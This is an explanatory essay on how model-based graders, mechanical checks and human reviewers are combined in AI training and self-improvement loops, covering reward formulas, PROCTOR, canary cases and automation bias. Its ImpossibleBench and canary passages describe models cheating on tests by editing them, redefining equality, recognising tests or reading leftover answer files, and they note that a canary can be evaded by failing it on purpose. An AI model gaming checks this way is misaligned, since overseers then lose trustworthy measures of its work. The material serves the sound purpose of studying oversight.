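where p is the chance that one draft passes. With eight drafts and a 5% pass rate, all of them fail about two-thirds of the time. Agrawal and colleagues counted the prompts on which every draft failed, for two small models on two sets of mathematics problems. Before training, the share was 42% to 46% on the easier set and 79% to 83% on the harder one. One pass of ordinary training reduced these figures by only two to six percentage points. On the harder set, a designer who gave a grader a tenth of the weight would in effect let it decide alone on about four prompts in five.

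The opposite can also happen. If the grader gives every candidate the same score, it decides nothing, however large its weight. In a plain sum this is obvious, because adding the same amount to every total changes no ranking. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, prove it for a more complicated reward. In their system, a planner writes out reasoning, a second model with fixed weights uses that reasoning to produce an answer, and an exact check marks the answer. The reward for a piece of reasoning is

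R = 0.5X + 0.5mu,

where X is 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails, m is the grader's score for the reasoning, and u is how much the reasoning raises the second model's success rate above what it achieves with no reasoning. If m equals the same constant c for every draft, the expected reward is

0.5(1 + c)q − 0.5cq₀,

where q is the success rate with the reasoning and q₀ the rate without it. For a given problem q₀ is the same for every draft, so the reward ranks the drafts exactly as the success rate does.

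Han and colleagues came close to this situation in practice when they asked an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model to apply the rubric. The model gave full marks to 573 of 600 pieces of reasoning, so its scores were almost no help in distinguishing one draft from another, even though they nominally carried half the weight.

A designer can bring each signal's influence closer to its stated weight by dividing the signal by its spread before adding it to the others. But this also inflates trivial differences. If every candidate's grade lies between 0.89 and 0.91, the rescaled grades count as much as if they had ranged from 0 to 1. A designer can judge the grader's authority better by measuring how often removing its score would change a decision than by reading the formula.

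### When a good grade offsets a failed check

The main objection to a weighted sum is that it lets a high score on one criterion make up for failure on another. That is reasonable for clarity and brevity, but not when the failure is a program that does not run or advice that would injure a patient.

In *OG-Rank*, Singh, Barrett and colleagues (2025) trained a model to rank medical orders, such as tests and prescriptions, for a clinician. A grader scored each output from −3 to 3 on five rubrics, weighted 3 for the decision, 2 for safety, and 1.5 each for clinical validity, specificity and format. Singh and colleagues included what they call hard vetoes, but a failed veto check only sets the score on its own rubric to −3. An output that fails on safety but scores 3 on everything else therefore gets 16.5 out of a possible 28.5, which is more than the 13.5 for an output that scores 3 on safety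 and 1 on everything else. The safety weight would have to exceed 7.5, the combined weight of the other four rubrics, to guarantee that a fully safe output beats one that fails on safety.

Tam and colleagues had a related problem in an early training run. Their model wrote each tool as code and a schema, a short description that tells another model how to call the code. The reward was the sum of a format check, tests on new questions, and half the grader's score. The share of tools that failed the format check rose from 2.6% at the fifth training step to 23.9% at the sixth, with many failing because the schema named a function that did not exist in the code. The format check gave such a tool zero, while the grader's scoring rules only halved its grade. If a broken tool receives a grade of 0.4, a weight of 0.5 still adds 0.2 to its reward.

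Whether that 0.2 does harm depends on the other drafts in the group of eight. If the other seven score zero, the average is 0.025, and training makes the broken tool more likely. If one of them works and scores 1.5, the average rises to about 0.21, and training makes the broken tool very slightly less likely, though it discourages the drafts that scored zero more. The harm is therefore greatest on hard problems, where no draft works.

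Tam and colleagues recommend either setting the grade to zero whenever the check fails or using the grade only to break ties among outputs that pass. Their revised rules give a zero grade to a schema that names a missing function. They also rewrote the grader's instructions so that it looks for this fault first.

Their account of the failure is not entirely consistent, however. They also say that the program stopped these broken tools before the grader saw them, in which case none of them earned the 0.2. On that version, the damage came from the high marks the grader gave to working tools built from many small functions. The model took this style so far that it lost track of the function named in the schema. Zeroing the grades of broken tools would not have prevented that, because the grades of working tools caused it. The evidence is also a single run that collapsed within two steps. The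 collapse came just after an update to another component, although Tam and colleagues found that the update explained little of the drop.

A supporter of weighted sums can reply that these systems used the wrong weights. The formula ln(p/(1 − p)) assumes that a signal's positive and negative results are equally reliable, which is not true of many deterministic checks. Suppose 99% of good changes pass a check and 50% of bad ones do. A pass is weak evidence, with a weight of ln(0.99/0.50), or 0.68. A failure has a weight of ln(0.50/0.01), or 3.91, which is more than the combined weight of two independent graders with an accuracy of 0.8. If good changes never failed the check, a failure would have infinite weight and would act as a veto. The mathematics behind weighted voting therefore supports a hard gate for some checks, and the mistake is to give a pass and a failure equal and opposite weights.

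### Experiments that compare sums with gates

Han and colleagues made the most direct comparison by training the same 7-billion-parameter planner on programming problems with different rewards. Their full reward multiplies the grade by the measured benefit u, so it works as a gradual gate. Reasoning that does not help the second model gets nothing for its grade, and reasoning that does harm loses more the higher its grade is. A plain sum lacks this protection. With equal weights, reasoning that lowers the success rate by 10 percentage points still earns more than reasoning that has no effect if its grade is more than 0.1 higher.

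| Reward used in training | Programming problems solved |
|---|---|
| No training | 50.49% |
| Exact tests alone | 52.28% |
| Tests plus grade | 51.55% |
| Grade × benefit, without the tests term | 52.69% |
| Tests plus grade × benefit | 54.89% |

Adding the grade to the tests did slightly worse than using the tests alone, although the gap was only about nine problems in roughly 1,200 and may be noise. Han and colleagues had trained the grader for the purpose, and on mathematics problems it ranked sound reasoning above deliberately damaged reasoning in 99% of held-out pairs. Despite that accuracy on prepared examples, adding its grade to the tests did not help on programming problems.

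The product beat the sum by 3.3 points, which is better evidence for tying the grade to a measured result. But the advantage depends on how Han and colleagues estimated the benefit. They ran the second model three times with the reasoning and three times without it. The score fell to 53.75% with one run of each kind and to 53.18% with five. They tested the plain sum on only one model and only on programming, so the gap may be a different size in other settings.

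Results from Tam and colleagues' final system support giving a grader some weight. The system treats the grade as a reward separate from the test results, with its own coefficient. A 4-billion-parameter model solved 78.3% of unfamiliar reasoning tasks with the grade and 67.8% without it. On questions about large tables, the figures were 40.4% and 18.3%, while on questions about images the grade made no difference. The grader evidently supplied information that the tests lacked. Tam and colleagues did not train a version of the final system that simply added the grade to the test results, so it is unclear whether keeping the two signals separate contributed to the gain.

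Other designers combine the two approaches by putting a gate in front of a sum. Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Change*, trained a tutoring agent that keeps files and records about each student. Its reward is

R = (1 − C)(0.35T + 0.35P + 0.30J),

where T measures whether the agent carried out the required actions, P whether it did them in the right order, and J is a grader's score for the teaching. C is 1 if the agent makes a forbidden change, such as altering a protected file or recording progress that the student has not made, and 0 otherwise. One forbidden change therefore wipes out the whole reward. Within the bracket, good teaching can still offset a missed step.

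The need for the gate was clear before training. Of 180 test sessions, 169 passed a grader's assessment of their content, but 77 of those failed stricter checks on what the agent had done. In one of the failed sessions, the agent wrote an accurate handout on conditional probability and then updated the student's profile as if the student had completed some work. After training, 23 of 168 sessions with acceptable content failed the strict checks, and the weighted success rate rose from 51% to 81%. Wang, Su and colleagues leave testing the reward components separately to future work, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the gate.

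The remaining remedy is to use the grader only to break ties, which can mean two things. Tam and colleagues propose using it to choose among outputs that have passed the exact check. In VeriGate, Agrawal and colleagues use it when every draft has failed. The learned grader then scores each step of the reasoning, and training favours steps that lead to better-scored continuations. When some drafts pass and others fail, training uses only the exact check. Agrawal and colleagues report that this method raised average accuracy on six benchmarks by about 20% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one.

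In VeriGate, the grader thus has no weight in ordinary cases but complete control on prompts where every draft fails. Even among the easier problems, more than two in five prompts were of this kind, and these are the prompts where the grader is hardest to check. Agrawal and colleagues found that its scores matched correctness reasonably well on an easier benchmark but much less well on harder ones, where it gave many correct solutions low scores.

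## The case for a grader that advises beneath checks it cannot override

Wahi argued in 2026 that a grader's approval should never be enough to change a system, and that checks fixed in code should be able to stop any change the grader approves. Wahi reached this view after running improvement loops for several months on contract analysis, legal compliance and code quality. In VeriGate, by contrast, the grader takes over wherever the exact check cannot separate the drafts.

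Wahi limits the grader to an advisory role mainly because a loop tends to keep the changes its grader overrates. Wahi first tried to fix a grader by rewriting its rubric, with little success. A parser or a count limit has faults of its own, but persuasive wording cannot change its result. Wahi still has a grader review the text of each change, but as one check among several.

### Who does what in PROCTOR

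PROCTOR, Wahi's system, improves the written instructions of an agent. It divides the work among four components.

| Component | Job | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Runs the tests, keeps the records, applies approved changes | May apply only changes that pass the checks and the review |
| Critic | Diagnoses why test cases failed | May not propose new wording |
| Optimizer | Drafts a small change, called a patch | Cannot run tests or apply its own patch |
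| Teacher | Grades the patch against a rubric | Cannot write or apply a patch |

The Optimizer is the loop's proposer and the Teacher is its grader. No component both proposes and applies a change, so a fault in the Optimizer or the Teacher alone cannot get a bad patch applied. The Orchestrator holds every tool, which concentrates risk, but Wahi accepts this because the checks then have to be enforced in only one place. The other three components start each round with no memory of earlier rounds and receive all their input from the Orchestrator.

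The Orchestrator applies a patch p to the current instructions S only if

M(p) ∧ T(p) = 1.

M is 1 if the patch passes every mechanical check, T is 1 if the Teacher approves it, and ∧ means "and". The Orchestrator then reruns the tests and keeps the patch only if

R(S ⊕ p) ≥ R(S),

where S ⊕ p is the patched instructions and R is the pass rate on the training cases, the ones that the Critic and the Optimizer may see. After a failure at any stage, the Optimizer gets up to three attempts at a repair before the Orchestrator abandons the round and restores the old instructions.

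Wahi sums up the design as "a mechanical rejection overrides a Teacher approval, never the reverse". But the "and" in the formula means a patch needs both approvals, so the Teacher can veto a patch that passed every mechanical check. This gives the Teacher more power than the word "advisor" suggests.

The test on R lets some useless or harmful patches through. It compares totals and accepts ties, so it keeps a patch that repairs three cases and breaks three others. It also keeps patches that have no effect, so the instructions can fill up with rules that do nothing.

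Wahi describes the protection as five layers:

1. The tested agent runs in a sandbox, without file tools or results from earlier tests, so it cannot look up the answers.
2. The Critic, Optimizer and Teacher exchange only text and see only training cases.
3. Mechanical checks limit a patch to one new example and two edits, or five edits if the Critic has called for restructuring. They also reject text that tells the agent to read files or run commands, and confirm that the patched instructions still parse and require the same output format.
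4. The Orchestrator sets some cases aside as a held-out set, never passes them to the other components, and reads only the overall pass rate on them.
5. Canary cases reveal cheating.

The third layer checks only for forms that someone has listed, so a patch that uses words the scan does not recognise to tell the agent to open a file will pass. The fourth layer is often missing, because PROCTOR creates no held-out set for a suite of fewer than 20 cases, and seven of Wahi's ten suites are that small. Even where a held-out set exists, a rise in the training pass rate without a rise in the held-out rate only triggers a warning, and the patch stays in place.

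### Canary cases

A canary case has a deliberately wrong reference answer, so no honest attempt can pass it. If an agent passes, it may have found the answers, or the scoring may be broken. Wahi's first canary was an accident. One of the 47 cases in a contract suite required the agent to flag an ordinary full stop as a fatal violation. Some runs still passed all 47 because the agents had read the expected answers in files left over from earlier tests. Without those files and the tools to read them, the pass rate was 68.1%.

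Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built the benchmark *ImpossibleBench* on this principle. They altered the tests for programming tasks to contradict the written specification, told the models to follow the specification, and counted every pass as cheating. When they altered one expected value per task, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks drawn from real software projects and 2.9% of those drawn from short, self-contained problems.

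Those rates suggest how many canaries a loop needs. If a system cheats on a share q of cases, and does so independently from case to case, k canaries expose it with probability

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

If an agent cheats 76% of the time, two canaries have a 94% chance of exposing it. If it cheats only 2.9% of the time, one canary has a 97% chance of missing it, and a designer would need about 100 canaries for a 95% chance of exposing it. Wahi recommends one canary per suite, which is enough to detect an agent that copies a whole answer file but not one that cheats occasionally. An agent that recognises the canary can also avoid detection by failing it on purpose.

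A case meant to be impossible may also turn out to be passable without cheating. Zhong and colleagues checked their altered tests for the software projects and had to remove up to 8.8% of them, because those tests accepted either the original correct solution or no solution at all. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) therefore recommends treating a canary pass as a reason to investigate rather than as proof of cheating, and keeping canaries out of the main score. In PROCTOR, keeping them separate would also protect the search. The Critic reads the training cases that failed, and an honest agent fails the canary every time, so a canary among the training cases would keep prompting patches that aim at its absurd answer.

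*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) recommends a related method, hiding a random value where an honest agent has no reason to look. An agent is very unlikely to produce a long random value by chance, so a match is stronger evidence than a passed canary case. But the method protects only the places where a designer has hidden a value.

The ImpossibleBench results also weaken the claim that fixed checks are safe from manipulation. Models passed the altered tests by editing them, by redefining "equals" so that every comparison succeeded, or by writing code that recognised the test and returned the answer it expected. Making the tests read-only stopped the edits but not the other two methods. Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to almost nothing, but also lowered honest performance on the original tasks. The models were from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.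 An agent cannot sway a unit test with flattery, but it may still find a way around a test it can see. PROCTOR's third layer therefore depends on the sandbox and information limits in the first two.

### What the checks stopped

Over about 50 rounds on ten suites, Wahi counted 13 occasions on which a check rejected or reversed a change.

| Reason | Count |
|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after the patch | 6 |
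| The patch told the agent to read files or run commands | 3 |
| The patch contained too many examples | 2 |
| A placeholder replaced the scoring rubric | 1 |
| The agent passed a canary case | 1 |

The Teacher had approved all six patches that lowered the pass rate, including one that cut it from 88.9% to 33.3%. If roughly one approved patch reached testing in each round, about one in eight approved patches made the results worse. This is Wahi's best evidence, because a loop that relied on the Teacher alone would have kept all six. But some of the smaller drops may have been noise, since Wahi ran each test once and rerunning an unchanged suite could change the result by one case.

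The other seven entries are less convincing. The two patches with too many examples had followed a different limit that PROCTOR gave the Optimizer. Wahi counts the placeholder as caught by the checks, but by the paper's own account, the automatic gate promoted the broken instructions and only a human audit caught them. The canary entry appears to be the accidental discovery in the contract suite, which happened before the design included canaries. That leaves nine cases in which the checks clearly worked as intended.

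Wahi's count also omits the patches that the Teacher rejected. PROCTOR never tests those, so nobody knows how many were good. Wahi did not run the loop without a Teacher for comparison. The figures are evidence that the checks catch the grader's mistakes, but they don't show whether the grader improves the result.

The Teacher is easier to justify on computing use. In one round on the largest suite, the Critic, Optimizer and Teacher together used about 15,000 tokens, the small units of text that models process, while testing used about 45 million. A Teacher that blocked one bad patch in 3,000 would save more computing than it used. The greater drawback is the loss of any good patch it blocks.

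### The arithmetic of double approval

Requiring two approvals can greatly improve decisions even when neither reviewer is very good. Suppose a proposer drafts 1,000 changes, of which 100 are good, and each reviewer passes 80% of good changes and 20% of bad ones. If the reviewers' errors are independent, the results are as follows.

| Approval required from | Good changes accepted | Bad changes accepted | Share of accepted changes that are good |
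|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| Both reviewers | 64 | 36 | 64% |
| Either reviewer | 96 | 324 | 23% |

Compared with relying on one approval, requiring both lets in four-fifths fewer bad changes but rejects 36% of the good ones, up from 20%. Accepting a change on either approval rejects only 4% of the good ones but lets in more than a third of the bad.

Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, analysed the same trade-off in organisations that choose projects. In a hierarchy, such as PROCTOR's acceptance rule, a project needs approval at each level. In a polyarchy, several units decide separately, so one may accept a project that another rejects.

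The better arrangement depends on the value of a good change, g, and the harm done by a bad one, c. Compared with a single reviewer, requiring both approvals gives up 16 good changes to avoid 144 bad ones, which is worthwhile if c is more than a ninth of g. If c is less than that, accepting either approval is best, because it adds 16 good changes and the 144 extra bad ones do less harm than those are worth. On these numbers, a single reviewer is never better than both alternatives. If c exceeds about 1.8 times g, even changes with two approvals do more harm than good overall, and the loop needs a third check. Each extra check also costs money, and *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) weighs the gains from further evaluation against that expense.

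PROCTOR's retries undo some of the benefit. Suppose the Optimizer gets three tries to win approval from one such reviewer, the revised drafts are no better than the first, and each verdict is independent. The chance that a bad change gets through rises from 20% to 49%, and the share of accepted changes that are good falls from 31% to 18%. Three tries at one reviewer work like a polyarchy, because one approval is enough. Real revisions may improve the patch, but Wahi acknowledges that they may also just make it more acceptable to the Teacher, since the Optimizer keeps the earlier objections in memory.

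The 64% figure also depends on the reviewers making different mistakes. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 yes-or-no votes from 28 language models on whether claims had support, solutions were correct, programs worked and answers were true. They estimated the correlation between the underlying judgements that produce two reviewers' votes. The median was 1.00 for two runs of the same model, and the average was about 0.6 for open models from different families.

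Under Li and Hai's statistical model, two reviewers from the earlier example with a correlation of 0.6 would jointly accept about 70 good changes and 89 bad ones. Good changes would then make up 44% of those accepted, instead of the 64% calculated for independent reviewers. With a correlation of 1, the second reviewer adds nothing and the share stays at 31%. Asking the same grader twice is therefore close to useless on tasks like these, and adding a grader from another model family gives well under half the gain that an independent reviewer would.

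This is the best argument for pairing a grader with a check of another kind. But an independent check can still contribute little. If the second reviewer is a format check that passes 99% of good changes and 90% of bad ones, the share of good changes among those accepted rises only from 31% to 33%. PROCTOR's mechanical checks are mostly like this, so the main protection against a plausible but harmful patch has to come from rerunning the tests.

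### Testing each change against cases that already worked

*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of rerun on a larger scale. The agent works on office software, command-line jobs and customer service. When its scores stall or fall, it can write itself a new rule, such as checking a file path before deleting anything. A program that the agent cannot edit decides whether the rule becomes permanent.

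The program reruns up to three earlier failures with the new rule in force, along with up to two protected cases, which are earlier sessions with good scores on some measures. Let Δ be the change in a score between the original session and the rerun. A rule passes only if

Δ ≥ 0.05 on the target measure in at least one failure, and

Δ > −0.05 on every measure in every rerun.

A gain on the target, however large, cannot make up for a drop elsewhere. This rule is stricter than PROCTOR's test, which allows repaired cases to offset broken ones.

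The target measure is a direct outcome if one is available, such as a program's confirmation that the task succeeded. Otherwise the test uses substitute scores, most of which come from a model. Tayebati and colleagues were right to prefer direct outcomes, but most decisions used substitutes. Of the 420 rules that passed the rerun test, 73 passed on a direct outcome and 200 on a judged estimate of whether the agent had completed its task.

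The test rejected 383 rules. Of these, 172 did not fix the failure that prompted them, and 211 fixed it but made something else worse. A loop that checked only whether a rule fixed its target failure would have kept all 211, and they would have made up a third of the rules it accepted from the same proposals.

The true number of harmful rules could be higher or lower. With only two protected cases, the test can easily miss damage elsewhere. It could also reject harmless rules, because agents behave differently from run to run, and Tayebati and colleagues did not measure how often a second rerun would give the same verdict. Five reruns scored on four measures give 20 opportunities for a random drop. If each independently had a 3% chance of crossing the limit, the test would reject 46% of harmless rules.

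Tayebati and colleagues compared agents with and without the harness in 16 pairings of a model and a set of tasks. The average task score was higher with the harness in all 16, but the difference was statistically clear in only two. In the clearer of these, the score rose from 0.701 to 0.723. Total spending was 1.72 times as high with the harness.

These gains do not show that the gate itself helps, because Tayebati and colleagues did not test a version that kept every new rule immediately and left the rest of the harness unchanged. On the command-line tasks, the program could not rerun sessions, so it used a weaker test that checks whether the original failure becomes rarer over the next three sessions and ignores side effects. That test accepted all 70 proposed rules, yet average scores rose for all four models. Rejecting bad rules therefore cannot explain the rises, which may be due to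 chance because each model had only ten tasks.

Testing changes one at a time can also miss cumulative damage. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the harness's advantage on office software fell from 0.017 in the first quarter of the tasks to −0.016 in the last, while the number of active rules grew from 13 to 70, even though every rule had passed its own test. This was the clearest decline among the five configurations for which Tayebati and colleagues tracked progress, and in three of the others the advantage grew. The harness also reruns stored cases with all the rules in force, but this check looks for a drop of at least 0.05 in a stored case, and the loss was smaller and spread across many tasks.

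During development, the evaluator was biased against the harmless tools the agent uses to read its own rules, and marked the agent down for using them. In a sample of its explanations, the evaluator blamed these tools 14% of the time and wrongly gave 31 scores of zero. After Tayebati and colleagues told it to treat the tools as neutral, the share fell to 0.17% and the wrong zeros to one. They argue that such errors can trigger needless repairs but cannot directly make a rule permanent, because a separate test decides that.

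The separation is only partial because, when there is no direct outcome, the rerun test uses the same judged scores that triggered the repair. A rule telling the agent to avoid the penalized tools could have raised its score and passed. All the reported comparisons used the corrected evaluator, so they do not show how well the gate works with a biased one.

### When a grader produces the final score

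PROCTOR has the same weakness. The comparison of R before and after a patch follows a fixed rule, but a model helps produce R in every agent suite. The code-quality suite, which Wahi uses to tune a grader, relies on a model in another way.

| Suites | Cases | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Two contract suites with free-form answers | 100 and 47 | A model decides whether each answer meets a written requirement |
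| Seven compliance suites | 9 to 19 each | Fixed rules mark the decision and the quoted passage, and a model marks the reasoning |
| One code-quality suite | 54 | Distance from reference ratings, 39 of which came from a model |

If the model that scores free-form answers gives higher scores to a certain confident tone, a patch that encourages this tone will pass the format checks, may well get the Teacher's approval, and will then raise R, although no check has measured whether the answers improved. In one of Wahi's own loops, a patch that added stock phrases sharply raised the reasoning score without making the agent any better at finding defects.

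PROCTOR's graders all come from one model family, which makes shared mistakes more likely. Li and Hai's correlation of 1.00 is probably too high for this case, since the Teacher reads a patch while the scoring model reads the resulting answers. But their verdicts are unlikely to be independent. On the free-form suites, PROCTOR therefore comes close to letting graders decide, within limits on the size and form of each change.

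The same problem affects Wahi's best evidence that PROCTOR's improvements generalise. On the largest suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on the 81 training cases (nine extra passes) and by 10.5 points on the 19 held-out cases (two extra passes). Every extra pass depended on a model's verdict. The two-case gain is not much larger than the one-case shift Wahi saw when nothing had changed.

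The work has also had little outside checking. Wahi is the sole author, has not released the system, and leaves its overall performance to a companion paper. The published rules and rubric are detailed enough for others to build a similar loop but not to reproduce these results. Still, the separation of powers and the order of the checks are easy to copy and take few resources to run, and a designer with a better final test could keep both.

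Scoring the free-form answers with a model from another family would help, though Li and Hai's results suggest that many errors would remain. The compliance suites have a firmer basis because PROCTOR's fixed rules use human contract reviewers' decisions and marked passages as the answer key. Even there, a bug in the import software reversed some of the reviewers' decisions, and the loop deleted correct rules to match the reversed decisions.

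## The case for final approval by people

A contract lawyer reading PROCTOR's edits might have asked why the loop was deleting correct rules. Some designers therefore want a person to make the final decision. In their designs, the grader sorts the proposed edits and describes what each would change, but no edit takes effect until a person accepts it.

The main argument for final approval by people is that they can notice when the goal itself is wrong. Suppose a shop's improvement loop finds that its customer service assistant passes more test cases if it offers a refund straight away. A script confirms that the refunds went through, and the grader scores the explanations highly for clarity. A manager may see that many of these customers would have been happy with a replacement. The checks worked as designed, but their designers hadn't accounted for the cost of unnecessary refunds.

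A person can also answer for a decision. A customer or regulator can demand an explanation from the manager who accepted a change, but nobody can discipline a grader. Some changes are also hard to reverse fully. For example, restoring the old instructions would not recover refunds the shop had already paid.

Scientific reviewing offers some evidence that people notice different problems than AI reviewers do. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compares human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. A panel of three AI reviewers covered 83% of the parts of a paper that a human panel commented on, but made only 46.3% of the same specific criticisms. The AI reviewers also repeated one another far more than the human reviewers did. But most of the points that only the AI reviewers raised were correct, so the result supports using both kinds of reviewer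 and doesn't settle which should make the final decision.

### Formal and real authority

A person who has final approval may still not control the decision. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. One of its examples is a top executive who routinely approves whatever the company's divisions propose.

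In their model, a principal has the right to decide and an agent recommends a project. The principal learns enough to judge the options with probability E, and the agent does so with probability e. An informed principal picks her own favourite, which is worth B to her. An uninformed one accepts the agent's favourite, which is worth αB to her on average, where α is between 0 and 1. Her expected payoff is

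EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E),

where g(E) is the cost of informing herself. The agent has real authority with probability (1 − E)e, which is the chance that only the agent is informed.

The same reasoning applies to a reviewer who receives recommendations from a grader, even if the grader has no interests of its own, because α can represent the grader's accuracy. The reviewer gains B(1 − eα) by becoming informed. If e is 1 and α rises from 0.90 to 0.98, that gain falls from 0.10B to 0.02B. A sensible reviewer therefore reads less as the grader improves, and the grader gains real authority even though the rules stay the same.

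A grader can have almost all the authority even when a human reviewer signs every acceptance. In the earlier example, a grader approved 26 of 100 drafts, and 8 of the 26 were bad. If the reviewer accepts 97% of the grader's approvals and never sees the drafts it rejected, the reviewer overturns fewer than one of the grader's 100 decisions. On average, at least seven of the eight bad drafts are still accepted.

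A reviewer who approves nearly all of a grader's recommendations may be careless, or may be careful and working with a grader that is nearly always right. To tell which, someone has to show the reviewer recommendations that are known to be bad.

### How well people catch bad recommendations

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of human approval in Claude Code, a programming agent that can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97% of these requests. In the test, 1,053 paid professional testers worked through coding sessions in which one request displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more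 requests.

The testers also caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the classifier the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. People also approve a command in a few seconds, but they usually give a proposed change to an AI system more attention. The test still gives a reason not to ask people for many small approvals in a row.

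*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez et al., 2024) reports a controlled experiment that comes closer to the work of reviewing a change. In it, 29 developers completed 72 reviews of short programs containing planted faults. Some developers started without an existing review, some started with a review by ChatGPT, and some started with a review that listed every planted fault and that they were told was also machine-written.

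| Starting point | Planted faults in the final review (median) | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No automated review | 50% | 42 minutes |
| ChatGPT's review | 50% | 56 minutes |
| Review listing every planted fault | 100% | 57 minutes |

ChatGPT's reviews contained 42% of the planted faults on average, and the developers who started with those reviews found few others. They kept 89% of the issues ChatGPT raised and focused on the lines it had marked. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) quotes a respondent who feared that reviewers would do this, assuming that "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it".

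The final reviews were therefore about as complete as the automated ones, whether those were poor or perfect. There was no sign that the automated reviews saved time, though the differences in time were not statistically significant. Tufano and colleagues recommend showing reviewers the automated review only after they have finished their own. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4 at the time, so the findings about the quality of its reviews are out of date, but developers may still tend to follow automated reviews.

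Psychologists call this tendency automation bias. In the largest of these experiments, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (*Bias in the Loop*, 2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables in company reports. Participants believed an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had prepared them and inserted errors. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but 31% when spotting the error required understanding the rules for what counts as an emission.

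Half the participants had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer figures than the other half, both wrong and right, and were slightly more accurate overall (68% against 66%). A bonus for the most accurate tenth had no clear effect. People who were sceptical of AI did better than people who liked it. Everyone saw suggestions, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done better without them. But the 31% is discouraging for final approval by people, because a mistaken goal is more like a misapplied rule than a swapped digit.

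Experts may be less prone to automation bias when they judge work in their own field. Nine of the studies reviewed in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias and four did not. All four tested experts on tasks from their own work, and the studies that found bias in similar conditions found much less of it. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial of AI reviews at a large conference in which only 13.8% of respondents said the AI review had changed their view of a paper, though people may not notice such an influence. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the size of the bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. A named expert who must defend each decision may therefore do much better than a paid tester.

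### How much a team can read

Even an excellent reviewer has limited time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company that set out in June 2025 to double the number of code changes per engineer by using AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes between January 2024 and April 2026. The volume of changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times.

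| Share of changes with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Silent approvals stayed at about half of all changes. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but silently approved roughly twice as many.

The share of changes that engineers later reversed did not rise. He and colleagues are cautious about concluding that the lost reviews had been doing little good, as a critic of human review might, because the reversal rate misses many defects and doesn't measure how hard the code will be to maintain. They studied a single company with generous AI budgets, and its developers chose when to adopt the tools, so other companies may see a different pattern.

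Anthropic has described the same pressure on its own work. The company says Claude now writes more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase, as Nolan (2026) reported in June. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* adds that human review has become the constraint, and HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that an automated Claude reviewer now checks every proposed code change. Anthropic also says that Claude can carry out a well-specified experiment but is much weaker at choosing which research goals to pursue. These are all the company's claims about its own product. If the claim about research is right, it is a stronger argument for keeping people in charge of goals than for having them read every line of code.

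A simple calculation shows when reading everything is possible. If R reviewers each have M minutes a day, and N changes a day take t minutes each, the share they can read is

RM / (Nt),

up to a maximum of 1. The table assumes that each reviewer has two hours a day, and takes the 42 and 56 minutes from the experiment by Tufano and colleagues.

| Changes a day | Reviewers | Minutes per review | Share read |
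|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 42 | 100% |
| 60 | 4 | 42 | 19% |
| 60 | 4 | 56 | 14% |
| 186 | 6 | 42 | 9% |
| 60 | 4 | 8 | 100% |

The fourth row starts from the second and applies the growth at the company that He and colleagues studied. In the last row, the team reads every change by spending eight minutes on each, which is probably too little time to find a subtle fault.

If the team in the second row reads every change properly before approving it, its backlog grows by about 49 changes a day. After 20 working days, about 970 changes are waiting, which is 85 days' work. If the team instead approves the changes it doesn't have time to read, and its reviewers spot half the faults in those they do read, it stops fewer than one bad change in ten.

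Some loops produce few enough changes for one person to read them all. The shop's loop proposes one rewrite a night, and Wahi's ran only about 50 rounds in total. Review capacity is a serious objection to final approval only in loops that produce changes much faster.

### The argument for taking people out

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argued that people should leave the loop wherever an objective measure exists. He had spent months tuning the training of a small language model by hand, then let an agent work on it overnight. According to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*, the agent found adjustments he had overlooked, including some whose interactions are easy for a person to miss.

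One successful night is weak evidence, but Karpathy's argument is sound for tasks like this one, where a program can measure how well a small model has learned. A person who vetoes measured improvements on instinct will sometimes be wrong. However, such tasks don't need a model-based grader either. Karpathy does not expect the gains to carry over smoothly to work that is harder to measure. "Anything that feels softer is, like, worse," he said. Model-based graders are used mostly for that softer work, so his argument gives little support for letting them replace people.

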